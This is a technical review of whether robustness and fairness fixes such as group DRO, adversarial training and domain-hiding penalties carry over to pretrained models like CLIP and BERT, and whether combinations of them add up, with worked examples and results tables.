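# Making large pretrained models trustworthy, and whether robustness and fairness fixes add up

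## Pretrained models, their failures and what it means for fixes to add up

A pretrained model is a machine-learning model that has been trained on a large, broad body of data, such as text or captioned pictures from the web, and that its developer or someone else then adapts to particular uses. Most current systems for reading and writing text and for recognising images are built on pretrained models. They share some well-known weaknesses. Accuracy drops when conditions change, tiny deliberate alterations to an input can change the answer, and a model can work much worse for one group of people than for another.

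Researchers have many fixes for untrustworthy models. A *fix* here is any change to the training data, inputs, weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts) or loss (the measure of error that training reduces) made to improve one trustworthiness property. Researchers developed many of these fixes when they trained fairly small models from scratch on a single dataset. It is still unclear whether each fix helps a pretrained model, and whether a developer who applies two fixes gets the benefit of both.

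### CLIP, Llama and the reasons to adapt them

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one part that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that turns text into a list of the same length. OpenAI trained the two parts together on 400 million image–caption pairs from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of pairs, compares every image's list with every caption's list, and adjusts the weights to make each image's list more similar to its own caption's list and less similar to the others.

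CLIP can sort images into classes that the user chooses after training. To sort photographs of pets, a user writes one caption per class ("a photo of a cat", "a photo of a dog") and picks the class whose caption lies closest to the image. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no further training on labelled photographs of cats and dogs.

Meta trained its language model Llama 3.1 to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous quantity of text. The resulting base model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, so developers put it through post-training, a further round of training on examples of the behaviour they want. The Allen Institute for AI made the assistant Tülu 3 from Llama 3.1 in this way, and its post-training data are public. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers assemble such data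 from many separate datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour, such as writing code or refusing harmful requests.

People adapt models like these instead of training new ones mainly because training is expensive. *FairCLIP* (2022), a paper on removing social bias from CLIP, calls retraining impossible given the scale of the image–text comparison in pretraining, and concludes that many older fairness methods are hard to carry over because they rely on retraining. Retraining is possible for a rich laboratory but practically impossible for nearly everyone else who uses the model. Adaptation also tends to give better results than training from scratch on a small dataset.

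The usual way to adapt a pretrained model is fine-tuning, which continues training its weights on a smaller, more specific dataset. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, while linear probing trains only the final layer. Parameter-efficient tuning trains a small set of weights, often newly added ones, and freezes the rest. By default, all of these methods use empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses the weights that give the lowest average loss on the training examples. Much of the trouble with the resulting models comes from minimising this average.

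### How they fail

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) gives the example of a classifier trained on cats and dogs only in daylight and then used at night.

A spurious feature is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably in use. *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (Liu, Chaudhary and Wang, 2023) gives the example of telling sea turtles from tortoises. Most pictures of sea turtles have blue water behind them, so a model can score well by looking at the background instead of the feet or the shell, which a marine biologist would check. That cue misleads the model when a sea turtle is on a beach. A shift in the data often exposes such a failure, but the beach picture, unlike the night photograph,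 need not contain anything new, since the training set may include plenty of sand. The difference matters because Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that pretraining helps with unfamiliar inputs but does little about misleading cues.

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the model gets them wrong. The alteration can be too small to see. In one standard test, the attacker may change each colour value in a picture by at most two steps on a scale of 255.

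*Evaluating CLIP* (2021) reported early evidence that CLIP treats groups unequally. In one test, CLIP classified 10,000 photographs of faces, with "animal", "gorilla" and two similar labels among the options. It put 4.9% of the faces in a non-human class, with rates ranging from 0.0% for one racial category in the dataset to 14.4% for another. These figures depend on which labels the tester offers, so they are better evidence that the disparity exists than of its size.

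Language models, and models that answer questions about images, can also produce harmful or untruthful text. Dataconomy's *Sony AI launches world's first ethical bias benchmark for AI images* (2025) reports that when Sony AI prompted models about crimes that people in photographs might have committed, the answers were toxic more often for people of African or Asian ancestry and for people with darker skin. Murray and colleagues give an example of an untruthful answer. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 replied, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13."

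These categories overlap. Sony's result is both harmful output and unequal treatment. The arithmetic answer is untrue, but its likely cause is a spurious feature, something in the form of the question that the post-training data had associated with contradicting the user. A fix for one failure can therefore improve or worsen another.

### What scale has done

Bigger models with more training data fail less often in most of these ways. For years the standard test of robustness to degraded images was ImageNet-C, which adds distortions such as blur and noise to photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) pointed out that web-scale training sets already contain images like these, so a high score may only show that the model was trained on them. They devised six highly artificial distortions, including mosaics of smaller pictures and overlaid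 geometric shapes, and compared 58 vision models with 19 human volunteers. The best models matched or beat the best people, so familiarity with the distortions can't fully explain the models' robustness.

Misleading cues have remained more of a problem. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models on questions such as what the weather is like in a sunny scene where somebody carries an umbrella. OpenAI's o3 answered 85.5% of ordinary questions correctly and 50.0% of those about synthetic pictures with a misleading cue. The test includes only cues that had misled at least one of three other models, which exaggerates the gap, though o3 was not used in the selection.

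With language, too, the gain from size depends on the kind of change. *FLUKE* (2025) compared the 8-billion-weight and 405-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.1 on mathematical word problems. With the larger model, failures after spelling changes fell from 10% to 2%, but failures after adding negation fell only from 22% to 18%. Larger models also do somewhat better against deliberate attacks, but *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes the effect as weak.

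### Measuring robustness and group performance

Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on an ordinary test set from the same source as the training data. It can be high even when a model fails badly on a small part of the data.

Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any group of examples, exposes this. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset for this purpose, Waterbirds, made by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. A standard image model fine-tuned with ERM reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on its worst group. Both figures are possible because, in a test set with the same mix as the training set, a model that misclassified every waterbird on land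 would lose only about 1.2 points of average accuracy.

Researchers still use worst-group accuracy. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, reports 57.3% on Waterbirds after ordinary training. The measure's weakness is that someone has to choose the groups, so a model can score well and still do poorly on a group that nobody thought to label.

Robustness to distribution shift needs more care to measure, because models that do better on the ordinary test also tend to do better on shifted data. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) give the example of two models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. One scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% on the shifted one, and the other scores 90% and 76%. The second model is more accurate on shifted data, but its accuracy drops by 14 points under the shift, while the first model's drops by 5.

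Their way out starts from a regularity. When they plotted 78 standard ImageNet models, with ordinary accuracy on one axis and shifted accuracy on the other, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line for ImageNetV2, a newer test set that came from repeating ImageNet's original collection procedure. Effective robustness is a model's height above that line:

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − the shifted accuracy that the line predicts from the model's ordinary accuracy

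Suppose the line predicts 70% for the model with 80% ordinary accuracy and 79% for the model with 90%. Their effective robustness is then +5 and −3 points.

A fix can raise effective robustness and still be useless if it lowers ordinary accuracy so much that the line predicts very low accuracy on the shifted data. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a fix causes. On a test that uses neighbouring video frames, models trained against adversarial examples had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, which put them above the line. For those with the common ResNet-50 design, average relative robustness was −8.5 points, so the training had made them less accurate on the shifted data.

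In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained and tested more than 3,000 models. They found the line relating ordinary accuracy to accuracy on shifted data across many datasets, architectures and training lengths, often with a fit above 0.99, where 1 is perfect. It failed on tissue slides from different hospitals, where models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at a new hospital. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that wrong labels in the training data, together with irrelevant features, can make the line slope downwards. Effective robustness is measured against the line, so it isn't meaningful where there is no line.

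A pretrained model may sit above the line because its pretraining data already included the supposed shift, which is the same objection raised against ImageNet-C. Adaptation can also move a model back towards the line. *CLIP*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, reports that fitting a classifier on top of CLIP's features raised accuracy by almost 10% on ImageNet but did not raise average accuracy on seven other datasets that test robustness.

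### When two fixes add up

Take any one of these measures and suppose that the model scores 60 before anyone intervenes. Fix A alone brings it to 70 and fix B alone to 68, so the gains are 10 and 8. If they simply added, the two fixes together would give 78. The departure from that sum is the interaction:

interaction = gain(A and B) − gain(A) − gain(B)

| Score with both fixes | Gain from both | Interaction | Verdict |
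|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | 17 | −1 | nearly additive |
| 71 | 11 | −7 | partial overlap |
| 64 | 4 | −14 | conflict |

If the joint score is 71, adding B to A gains one point. The two fixes probably correct mostly the same errors, and B may not be worth adding, but it does no harm. If the joint score is 64, adding B loses six of the ten points A gained. The interaction can also be positive. A joint score of 82 would mean that each fix works better when combined with the other.

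A ceiling on scores distorts this arithmetic. Suppose the baseline scores 90 out of 100, A alone raises it to 96, and B alone raises it to 95. If the gains added up perfectly, the joint score would be 101, which is above the maximum. A removes 60% of the baseline's errors and B removes 50%. If each still removes the same share when the other is present, 2 errors in 100 remain and the joint score is 98. The interaction is then −3, even though neither fix interfered with the other.

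The choice of scale matters even when accuracy is far from 100%. Accuracy can't go below 0 or above 100%, so Miller and colleagues plot it on a probit scale, which stretches the two ends out to infinity and makes a point gained near 100% count for more than a point gained near 50%. On that scale the joint score of 77 is almost exactly additive, with no shortfall. The joint score of 64 shows a conflict on any such scale, because it is below what either fix achieves alone and stretching a scale never changes which of two scores is higher. Claims of conflict in this sense therefore depend less on the choice of scale than claims that two fixes are "nearly" or "not quite" additive.

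They are also less affected by noise. An interaction combines four measured scores, and if each has an independent standard error of one point, the interaction has a standard error of two points. An interaction of −14 is then distinguishable from zero, but one of −1 could be noise.

Often the two fixes have different aims, say A for worst-group accuracy and B for resistance to attacks. The comparison then has to be run once for each measure. If B alone has no effect on worst-group accuracy, the interaction on that measure is whatever B adds to A's gain or takes from it. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) gives some ground for optimism. It scored more than 500 models on five properties, including accuracy under shift and under attack, and found that the properties were largely independent and that fine-tuning from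 large pretrained models raised the overall score. But the study compares models, and a particular pair of fixes can still interfere with each other even when the properties they target are uncorrelated across models.

Results for language models are less encouraging. *From Interpretability to Control* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reviews six years of a workshop on trustworthy language technology and cites a 2024 study of adapters, small trainable modules that developers insert into a frozen model. The adapters kept accuracy close to that of full fine-tuning, but their effect on fairness varied by group, and in some settings they made existing bias worse.

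The formula also treats "A and B" as a single condition. But when a developer applies the fixes one after another, A then B may score differently from B then A. This difference is called order sensitivity, and each order has its own interaction.

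## One training objective behind most fixes

Retesting every older fix on every pretrained model is impractical, but Liu and colleagues give a reason to expect the fixes to carry over. In their survey, they argue that most fixes make one of three changes to ordinary training, and that the usual ways of adapting a pretrained model are also ordinary training, with a different starting point or a different set of trainable weights. If both claims hold, a developer can apply any of the three changes with any adaptation method.

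### Adaptation as ordinary training

As a formula, ordinary training (ERM) is:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x; θ), y)

Here x is an input, such as a photograph, and y is its correct label. The model f has weights θ, so f(x; θ) is its prediction. The loss is ℓ, and Σ adds it up over all n training examples.

Full fine-tuning minimises the same expression, but θ starts at the pretrained weights instead of at random numbers. Developers also tend to take small steps and stop early, so the final weights stay close to the pretrained ones.

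Parameter-efficient tuning divides the weights into a large frozen set Θ and a much smaller trained set θ:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x; [Θ, θ]), y)

The trained set is often an adapter. As Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from models beyond fine-tuning*, describe it, an adapter takes the list of numbers h that one layer of the model produces, squeezes it into a shorter list, applies a simple nonlinear function s, expands the result to the original length and adds it to h:

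new h = s(h · W_down) · W_up + h

Only the matrices W_down and W_up need training. If W_up is all zeros, the adapter doesn't change how the pretrained model works. In *Parameter-efficient Modularised Bias Mitigation via AdapterFusion*, Kumar, Lesota and colleagues (2023) adapted a small version of Google's language model BERT by training about 330,000 weights, instead of the 11.2 million that full fine-tuning would have trained.

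Prompting freezes the whole model and changes its input:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(p(x; θ); Θ), y)

The function p alters the input before it reaches the model, typically by attaching trained lists of numbers to it. A prompt made of real words is a special case. *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses trained lists with CLIP. For the Waterbirds dataset, it replaces the words "a photo of a" in each class caption with six of them. The formula fits a little loosely here, since the training changes the caption and leaves the photograph as it was.

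### Three changes to the loss

One group of fixes penalises features that reveal which domain or group an example belongs to. A domain is a source of data, such as one hospital or one style of picture. The objective gains a second term:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ [ℓ(f(x; θ), y) − λ ℓ(g(f_k(x; θ); φ), d)]

Here f_k(x; θ) is the list of numbers the main model produces after its first k layers, and g is a small side classifier, with its own weights φ, that predicts d from that list. The label d is whatever the developer wants to hide, such as the hospital a tissue slide came from or the gender of a text's author. The number λ sets how much hiding d counts relative to accuracy. The minus sign makes the total fall when g predicts d badly.

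A side classifier that nobody had trained would do badly whatever the features contained, so its weights come from the opposite problem:

minimise over φ: Σ ℓ(g(f_k(x; θ); φ), d)

Training therefore resembles a two-player game. One step improves g on the current features. The next holds g fixed and changes the main model to improve its own predictions and worsen those of g. The steps have to alternate because information about d that disappears from one part of the features may survive in another, where an updated g can use it. Kumar and colleagues used a common shortcut called gradient reversal, which calculates how the features should change to help g, then flips the sign of that signal before it reaches the main model.

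Suppose λ is 0.5 and d has two equally common values. One set of features gives a main loss of 0.30 and a side loss of 0.20, for a total of 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. A second set gives a main loss of 0.35 and a side loss of 0.69, the same as guessing d by coin flip, for a total of about 0.35 − 0.345 = 0.005. Training therefore favours the second set, which hides d but is slightly less accurate.

Another group of fixes trains on the worst allowed alteration of each input:

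minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ max ℓ(f(x′; θ), y), where the maximum is over all x′ with dist(x′, x) ≤ ε

Here x′ is an altered copy of x, dist measures how far apart the two are, and ε is the largest distance allowed. Training first adjusts each input in small steps that raise the loss, keeping it within ε of the original. It then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered input. If dist is the largest change to any colour value and ε is 2/255 of the colour range, this is training against the standard attack described earlier. Liu and colleagues treat data augmentation as a case of the same formula, with other alterations allowed, such as a new background. But much augmentation adds altered copies and averages the loss over them, without searching for the worst one.

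The remaining change gives examples unequal weights:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ α(x, y, θ) ℓ(f(x; θ), y)

Setting every α to 1 gives ERM back. Since α can depend on θ, an example's weight can rise while the model does badly on it. Sagawa and colleagues, who made Waterbirds, used a version called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO:

minimise over θ, maximise over q: Σ q_g L_g(θ)

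L_g is the average loss in group g, and the weights q_g are at least zero and sum to 1. The exact maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss, but in practice the weights move gradually. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) adapts pretrained models for spreadsheet-like data. It first raises the weights of the groups with larger losses, then holds the weights fixed while it updates the trained part of the model.

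A developer can also put α into either of the other two formulas.

### The nine combinations

Three loss changes and three adaptation methods give nine combinations. Liu and colleagues' survey cites some of the published examples, including *Adversarial soft prompt tuning for cross-domain sentiment analysis* (Wu and Shi, 2022), which hides a text's domain while training a prompt, and *RoChBert* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022), which fine-tunes BERT on adversarial Chinese text. Xie and Lukasiewicz tried one augmentation fix with several adaptation methods in *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models* (2023). The fix swaps words such as "he" and "she" in the training text so that groups appear equally often.

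| Change to the loss | Full fine-tuning | Parameter-efficient tuning | Trained prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the domain or group | Kumar and colleagues: BERT | Kumar and colleagues: BERT with adapters | Wu and Shi: sentiment across domains |
| Train on altered inputs | Zhang and colleagues: BERT for Chinese | Xie and Lukasiewicz: BERT and GPT-2 with adapters | Xie and Lukasiewicz: BERT and GPT-2 |
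| Weight examples unequally | Sagawa and colleagues: image model on Waterbirds | *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* | Jiang and colleagues: CLIP |

The word-swapping entries fit only loosely, because they use a fixed alteration instead of searching for the worst one. The combinations also don't work equally well. Xie and Lukasiewicz found that adapters were consistently the most effective parameter-efficient method against gender bias, and that trained prompts worked better for GPT-2 than for BERT. With every method, swapping words was less effective against racial and religious bias than against gender bias.

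### One combination in numbers

Jiang and colleagues combined unequal weights with a trained prompt, and their rule for the weights is simple enough to work by hand. Before scaling, each example in group g gets the weight

w_g = (1/N_g) · exp[η(1 − p_g)]

N_g is the number of examples in the group, and p_g is the average probability the model assigns to their correct labels. The setting η controls how much extra weight a difficult group gets. The rule then scales the weights so that they sum to 1 within each class.

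Suppose a class has 100 waterbird pictures, 95 on water and 5 on land, and η is 1. Under the current prompt (prompt A), the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 for every picture on water and 0.3 for every picture on land. The unscaled weights are exp(0.1)/95 ≈ 0.0116 and exp(0.7)/5 ≈ 0.403, so each land picture counts about 35 times as much as each water picture. After scaling, the five land pictures have 65% of the weight in the class, compared with 5% under ERM.

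Suppose another setting of the trained numbers, prompt B, gives probabilities of 0.8 on water and 0.7 on land. The loss for one picture is minus the natural logarithm of the probability.

| Prompt | Probability correct, on water | Probability correct, on land | ERM loss | Reweighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.160 | 0.815 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.230 | 0.309 |

ERM still favors A, but the reweighted objective now favors B. In Jiang and colleagues' method, each update then combines 30% of the newly computed weights with 70% of the old ones, so the land pictures' share would fall from 65% to about 61%.

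CLIP stays frozen throughout, so the lists of numbers it computes from the photographs don't change. Prompt B can exist only if those lists already contain enough information to recognise a waterbird on land. Reweighting can only select a better prompt, so it can't add information that the lists lack.

For Waterbirds, the information was evidently there. With a large version of CLIP, ordinary prompt training reached 58.4% accuracy on the worst group and the reweighted version reached 86.5%, while average accuracy fell only from 90.8% to 90.2%. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in which blond hair is correlated with being female, CLIP scored 82.9% on its worst group before any training. Ordinary prompt training reduced that to 23.9%, while the reweighted version raised it to 88.4%. On this evidence, at least one of the old fixes works very well on a pretrained model.

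### Two conjectures

Liu and colleagues conjecture from their framework that combining new adaptation methods with the three loss changes, as those methods appear, will make large models more trustworthy. They also suggest that a model would benefit from both preference training and the statistical fixes, because human ratings are good for teaching qualities that are hard to define mathematically, such as politeness, while statistical methods are better for robustness and fairness. This fits developers' early evaluations, in which preference training improved truthfulness but did not reduce bias between social groups.

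*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) combines several of these pieces in a single objective. It starts from direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on pairs of answers to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. It then adds group weights, a worst-case change to the numbers that represent the prompt, and a penalty that allows for some human preferences being wrong. Each addition has its own setting for how large a shift to guard against. Setting the last two to zero reduces the method to a form of group DRO.

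Jian and Yang report results equal to or better than existing methods under several kinds of shift. They also prove that, with enough data, training finds the weights that minimise the combined objective. The guaranteed error shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the size of the smallest group, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many examples from that group. The theorem covers a simplified class of models, and it does not establish whether each addition to the objective keeps the benefit it has when used alone.

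### Where the argument is weak

Fitting the formula is weak evidence that a fix will work. Liu and colleagues mention that attempts to defend against adversarial examples with the group-hiding penalty did not seem to achieve much. They also acknowledge that the inventors of the methods they list may not have been thinking in terms of the formula. The examples published since 2023 are slightly better support, because the framework had already implied that such combinations were possible.

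The formulas also leave out things that decide whether a fix works. The formula for full fine-tuning is identical to the one for training from scratch, so it omits what pretraining contributes through the starting weights and the decision to stop early. Reweighting has a similar gap, because a large network can fit its training examples so closely that every loss is practically zero, whatever its weight. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for testing robustness, reports that Sagawa and colleagues got good worst-group results from such networks when they combined group DRO with strong regularisation, which stops the losses from vanishing. The same α can therefore help in one training run and do almost nothing in another.

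The most direct test of whether old fixes carry over comes from Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* They fine-tuned an open version of CLIP on several kinds of picture, such as sketches and product photographs, and tested it on a kind left out of the fine-tuning. They also tested CORAL, an older fix that makes features statistically similar across domains. CORAL has the same aim as the group-hiding penalty but uses no side classifier. Averaged over five datasets, the pretrained model scored 71.5% without fine-tuning, 65.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and 65.0% with CORAL. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore lowered the score, and CORAL recovered none of the loss.

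CORAL might do better with settings tuned for this model. Still, methods other than the three loss changes helped most in this test. MIRO, which penalises drift from the pretrained model's features, scored 75.0%. MPA, which averages the model's weights over training, scored 73.6%.

In the same experiment, MIRO gained 9.5 points over ordinary fine-tuning and MPA gained 8.1, but together they gained 12.2, an interaction of −5.4. On pictures that the pretrained model had matched poorly with their correct captions, Teterwak and colleagues found gains of 5.4 for MIRO, 6.0 for MPA and 10.2 for both together, an interaction of only −1.2. A plausible explanation is that both methods mostly protect the same pretrained knowledge on familiar pictures. Familiar pictures also leave less room for improvement, which may account for some of the difference.

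Adding two penalties to a training objective does not necessarily add their benefits. For example, (θ − 1)² is smallest at θ = 1 and (θ + 1)² is smallest at θ = −1, but their sum is smallest at θ = 0, where neither term is at its minimum. How much two real penalties conflict depends on the data and on which weights are trained.

Kumar and colleagues encountered this when they applied the group-hiding penalty twice, once for gender and once for age. They trained the small BERT to detect whether a tweet mentions another user, then trained new classifiers to recover the author's gender and age from the model's features. Lower scores are better, and guessing would score 50% for gender and 20% for age.

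| What the training hides | Gender recovered | Age group recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.4% | 30.8% |
| Gender only | 54.6% | 25.5% |
| Age only | 57.3% | 22.3% |
| Both, with full fine-tuning | 59.1% | 24.9% |
| Both, with a separate adapter for each | 53.3% | 21.9% |

With full fine-tuning, hiding both attributes left more gender information than hiding either one alone, which is a conflict in the strict sense. Kumar and colleagues avoided it with separate adapters, while still using one penalty for gender and one for age. They trained each adapter alone, then froze both and trained a small layer to combine them. In a larger BERT, the conflict over gender disappeared even with full fine-tuning. The result for age was again worse than when hiding age alone, but it varied too much between runs to be conclusive. Whether the two penalties conflicted therefore depended on the model's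 size and on where and when training applied them, none of which the loss formula specifies.

### Someone has to name the false cue

Each loss change requires the developer to specify something. The hiding penalty needs d, training on altered inputs needs a definition of the allowed alterations, and reweighting needs a rule for α. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and hold that nobody can study trustworthy machine learning without prior knowledge of what the people relying on a model want from it. Some methods include such knowledge less visibly. For example, one design uses a side classifier restricted to texture, so the developer has already decided that texture is the false cue.

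Pretrained models make it easier to label groups in the data. Jiang and colleagues used CLIP to sort bird pictures by background, with captions such as "a photo of a bird on water", instead of having people label every picture. Even for the group where it did worst, CLIP identified the background correctly 72.0% of the time. Someone still had to suspect that the background was a problem and write the captions. The researchers also tried methods that don't require anyone to suspect a particular feature, but these did much worse. Grouping similar pictures automatically scored 17.9% on the same measure, and treating a model's mistakes as the minority group scored 16.1%.

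*Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (2024) points out that most work on false cues assumes someone can identify them, and proposes a way to adapt CLIP without group labels. Another option is to group examples by difficulty, as *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) does in applying group DRO to a language model's reasoning training. This doesn't require anyone to identify a cue, but the weights will counter a cue only if the examples on which it misleads the model are among the difficult ones.

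*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) uses learning theory to study how many stated requirements a model must be trained on before it also meets related ones that nobody stated. The developer gives each stated requirement its own loss, examples and pass mark, and can state only a limited number. The answer depends on assumptions about how the stated and unstated requirements are connected, so a developer who has never thought of a particular false cue is protected only if those assumptions cover it.

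## What pretraining cures and what rebalancing the data must add

In the training formulas, pretraining only sets the starting weights. Cohen-Wang and colleagues asked how much those weights still matter after fine-tuning. Their rule of thumb is that pretraining helps with unfamiliar inputs but not with false cues. If that is right, a developer needs a separate fix for the cues, and the benefits of that fix and of pretraining should nearly add up, because the two correct different errors.

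### What the starting weights can change

Cohen-Wang and colleagues first solved the problem for logistic regression, a model that multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means one class and a negative total the other. They make two assumptions. The training inputs leave at least one direction unused, as happens when some feature is zero in all of them, and the training loss has a lowest value, which rules out data that the model can separate perfectly. Gradient descent, which lowers the loss through many small changes to the weights, then ends at

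trained weights = w_data + (the part of w_start at right angles to all the training inputs)

Here w_data depends only on the fine-tuning data, and w_start is the set of weights before fine-tuning.

The proof relies on each step of gradient descent changing the weights by a weighted sum of the training inputs. Training therefore can't move the weights in a direction orthogonal to every training input. In the remaining directions, the loss has a single minimum, which training reaches from any starting weights.

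Suppose a model tells cats (positive) from dogs (negative) using two features. The setting is +1 indoors and −1 outdoors. The eye reflection from a camera flash is +1 for a typical cat, −1 for a typical dog and 0 in any daytime photograph. The fine-tuning data are all daytime photographs, half of them of cats, with 90% of the cats indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors. The loss is lowest when the model gives an indoor animal a 90% chance of being a cat, which requires a weight of ln 9, or about 2.2, on the setting. The weight on eye reflection keeps its starting value because that feature is 0 in every fine-tuning photograph. Suppose that value is 3 for a pretrained model, whose earlier data included night photographs, and 0 for a model trained from scratch.

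| Photograph | Features | Score from scratch, weights (2.2, 0) | Score when pretrained, weights (2.2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat outdoors by day | (−1, 0) | −2.2, "dog" | −2.2, "dog" |
| Cat outdoors at night | (−1, 1) | −2.2, "dog" | +0.8, "cat" |

One in ten cats in the training data was outdoors, so the daytime cat is within the range of that data, and pretraining doesn't change its score. Both models use the setting as a cue and misclassify the cat. Only the night-time cat's score depends on the second weight.

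Pretraining can also do harm there. If the second weight had started at −3, the night-time cat would have scored −5.2. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which a model pretrained on ImageNet, which has a tennis ball class, stayed sensitive to tennis balls after fine-tuning on a dataset without that class.

Fine-tuning a real network also changes the features and usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum. The theorem therefore suggests how a large network will behave but doesn't prove it.

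### Tests on ImageNet

Cohen-Wang and colleagues first tested existing models. They fitted a line relating accuracy on ordinary data to accuracy on shifted data for 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet, then measured how far above it 55 pretrained models lay after fine-tuning on ImageNet (their effective robustness). On sketches of the same kinds of object, some pretrained models were well above the line. On ImageNetV2, the highest effective robustness of any pretrained model was 1.80%, although the largest had a billion weights and was pretrained on two billion image–text pairs.

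They then built four shifts by altering ImageNet pictures, so that they knew exactly which ones introduced something new.

| Shift | What differs between training and test | New in the test pictures? | Effective robustness from pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading tint | Half the training pictures have a colour tint specific to their class; all test tints are random | No | Close to zero |
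| Class frequencies | 500 classes are rare in training and common in the test, and the other 500 the reverse | No | Close to zero |
| Unseen tint | Only the test pictures have tints | Yes | Substantial |
| Flip | The test pictures are upside down | Yes | Substantial |

The pretrained image models were CLIP and AugReg. The researchers fine-tuned each in more than one way, including linear probing before full fine-tuning, but none of the variants helped with the first two shifts. Very gentle fine-tuning preserved some effective robustness to the misleading tint because it kept CLIP close to its zero-shot starting point, but those settings generally gave lower accuracy on both the ordinary and the shifted pictures.

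Natural shifts are harder to sort. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell ImageNet pictures from those in a shifted dataset, and used it to separate the shifted pictures that could plausibly have come from ImageNet (the familiar ones) from the rest. Among sketches and artistic renditions, pretraining helped much more on the unfamiliar pictures than on the familiar ones, even after the researchers allowed for the unfamiliar ones being harder. However, only 162 of about 50,900 sketches were familiar. On ImageNetV2, where the classifier counted 8,080 of 10,000 pictures as unfamiliar, pretraining hardly helped with either group. They suggest this is because ImageNetV2 looks much like ImageNet and is difficult for other reasons. That is plausible, but it means that sorting pictures this way doesn't reliably predict where pretraining will help.

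### When some examples contradict the cue

An earlier result seems to contradict the rule. According to Cohen-Wang and colleagues, Tu and colleagues found in 2020 that pretraining can make language models more robust to spurious features. The pretrained models generalised better from the few training examples in which such a feature pointed to the wrong answer.

The tint experiment had a similar result. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave 90% of the training pictures their class's own tint, instead of 50%, pretrained models did show some effective robustness. The researchers reason that pictures without that tint are then so rare in training that they are almost new to the model, so handling them resembles extrapolation. If so, the two findings are compatible, but the difference between a biased dataset and an unfamiliar input is a matter of degree.

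Counterexamples in the training data make a large difference to pretrained models. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, fine-tuned ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, on versions of Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 38.4% when every training bird had its usual background, 73.8% when 5% did not, and 91.9% when the backgrounds were evenly mixed. All three models were pretrained, so the experiment doesn't measure what pretraining contributed, but it shows that balancing the backgrounds added 18.1 points even when the data already included some counterexamples.

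### Group DRO, Just Train Twice and last-layer retraining

Three well-known methods for rebalancing differ mainly in how many group labels they need. Group DRO needs a label for every training example. In Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm, each step picks an example, multiplies its group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescales the group weights to sum to 1. It then updates the model, making a larger update when that group's weight is higher. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.1 and 1.5, one weight update for each group, with η set to 1, moves the weights to about 0.20 and 0.80.

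On its own, this made no difference on CelebA, because the training loss all but vanished in every group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore restrained the model, either with a strong penalty on large weights or by stopping training early. They also tested BERT on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" are a misleading sign that the second sentence contradicts the first. Their worst-group accuracies show how the restraint and group DRO combine:

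| Dataset and restraint | Neither | Restraint only | Group DRO only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 60.0% | 21.3% | 76.9% | 84.6% | +46.4 |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 41.1% | 37.8% | 41.1% | 86.7% | +48.9 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 65.7% | 66.0% | 66.4% | 77.7% | +11.0 |

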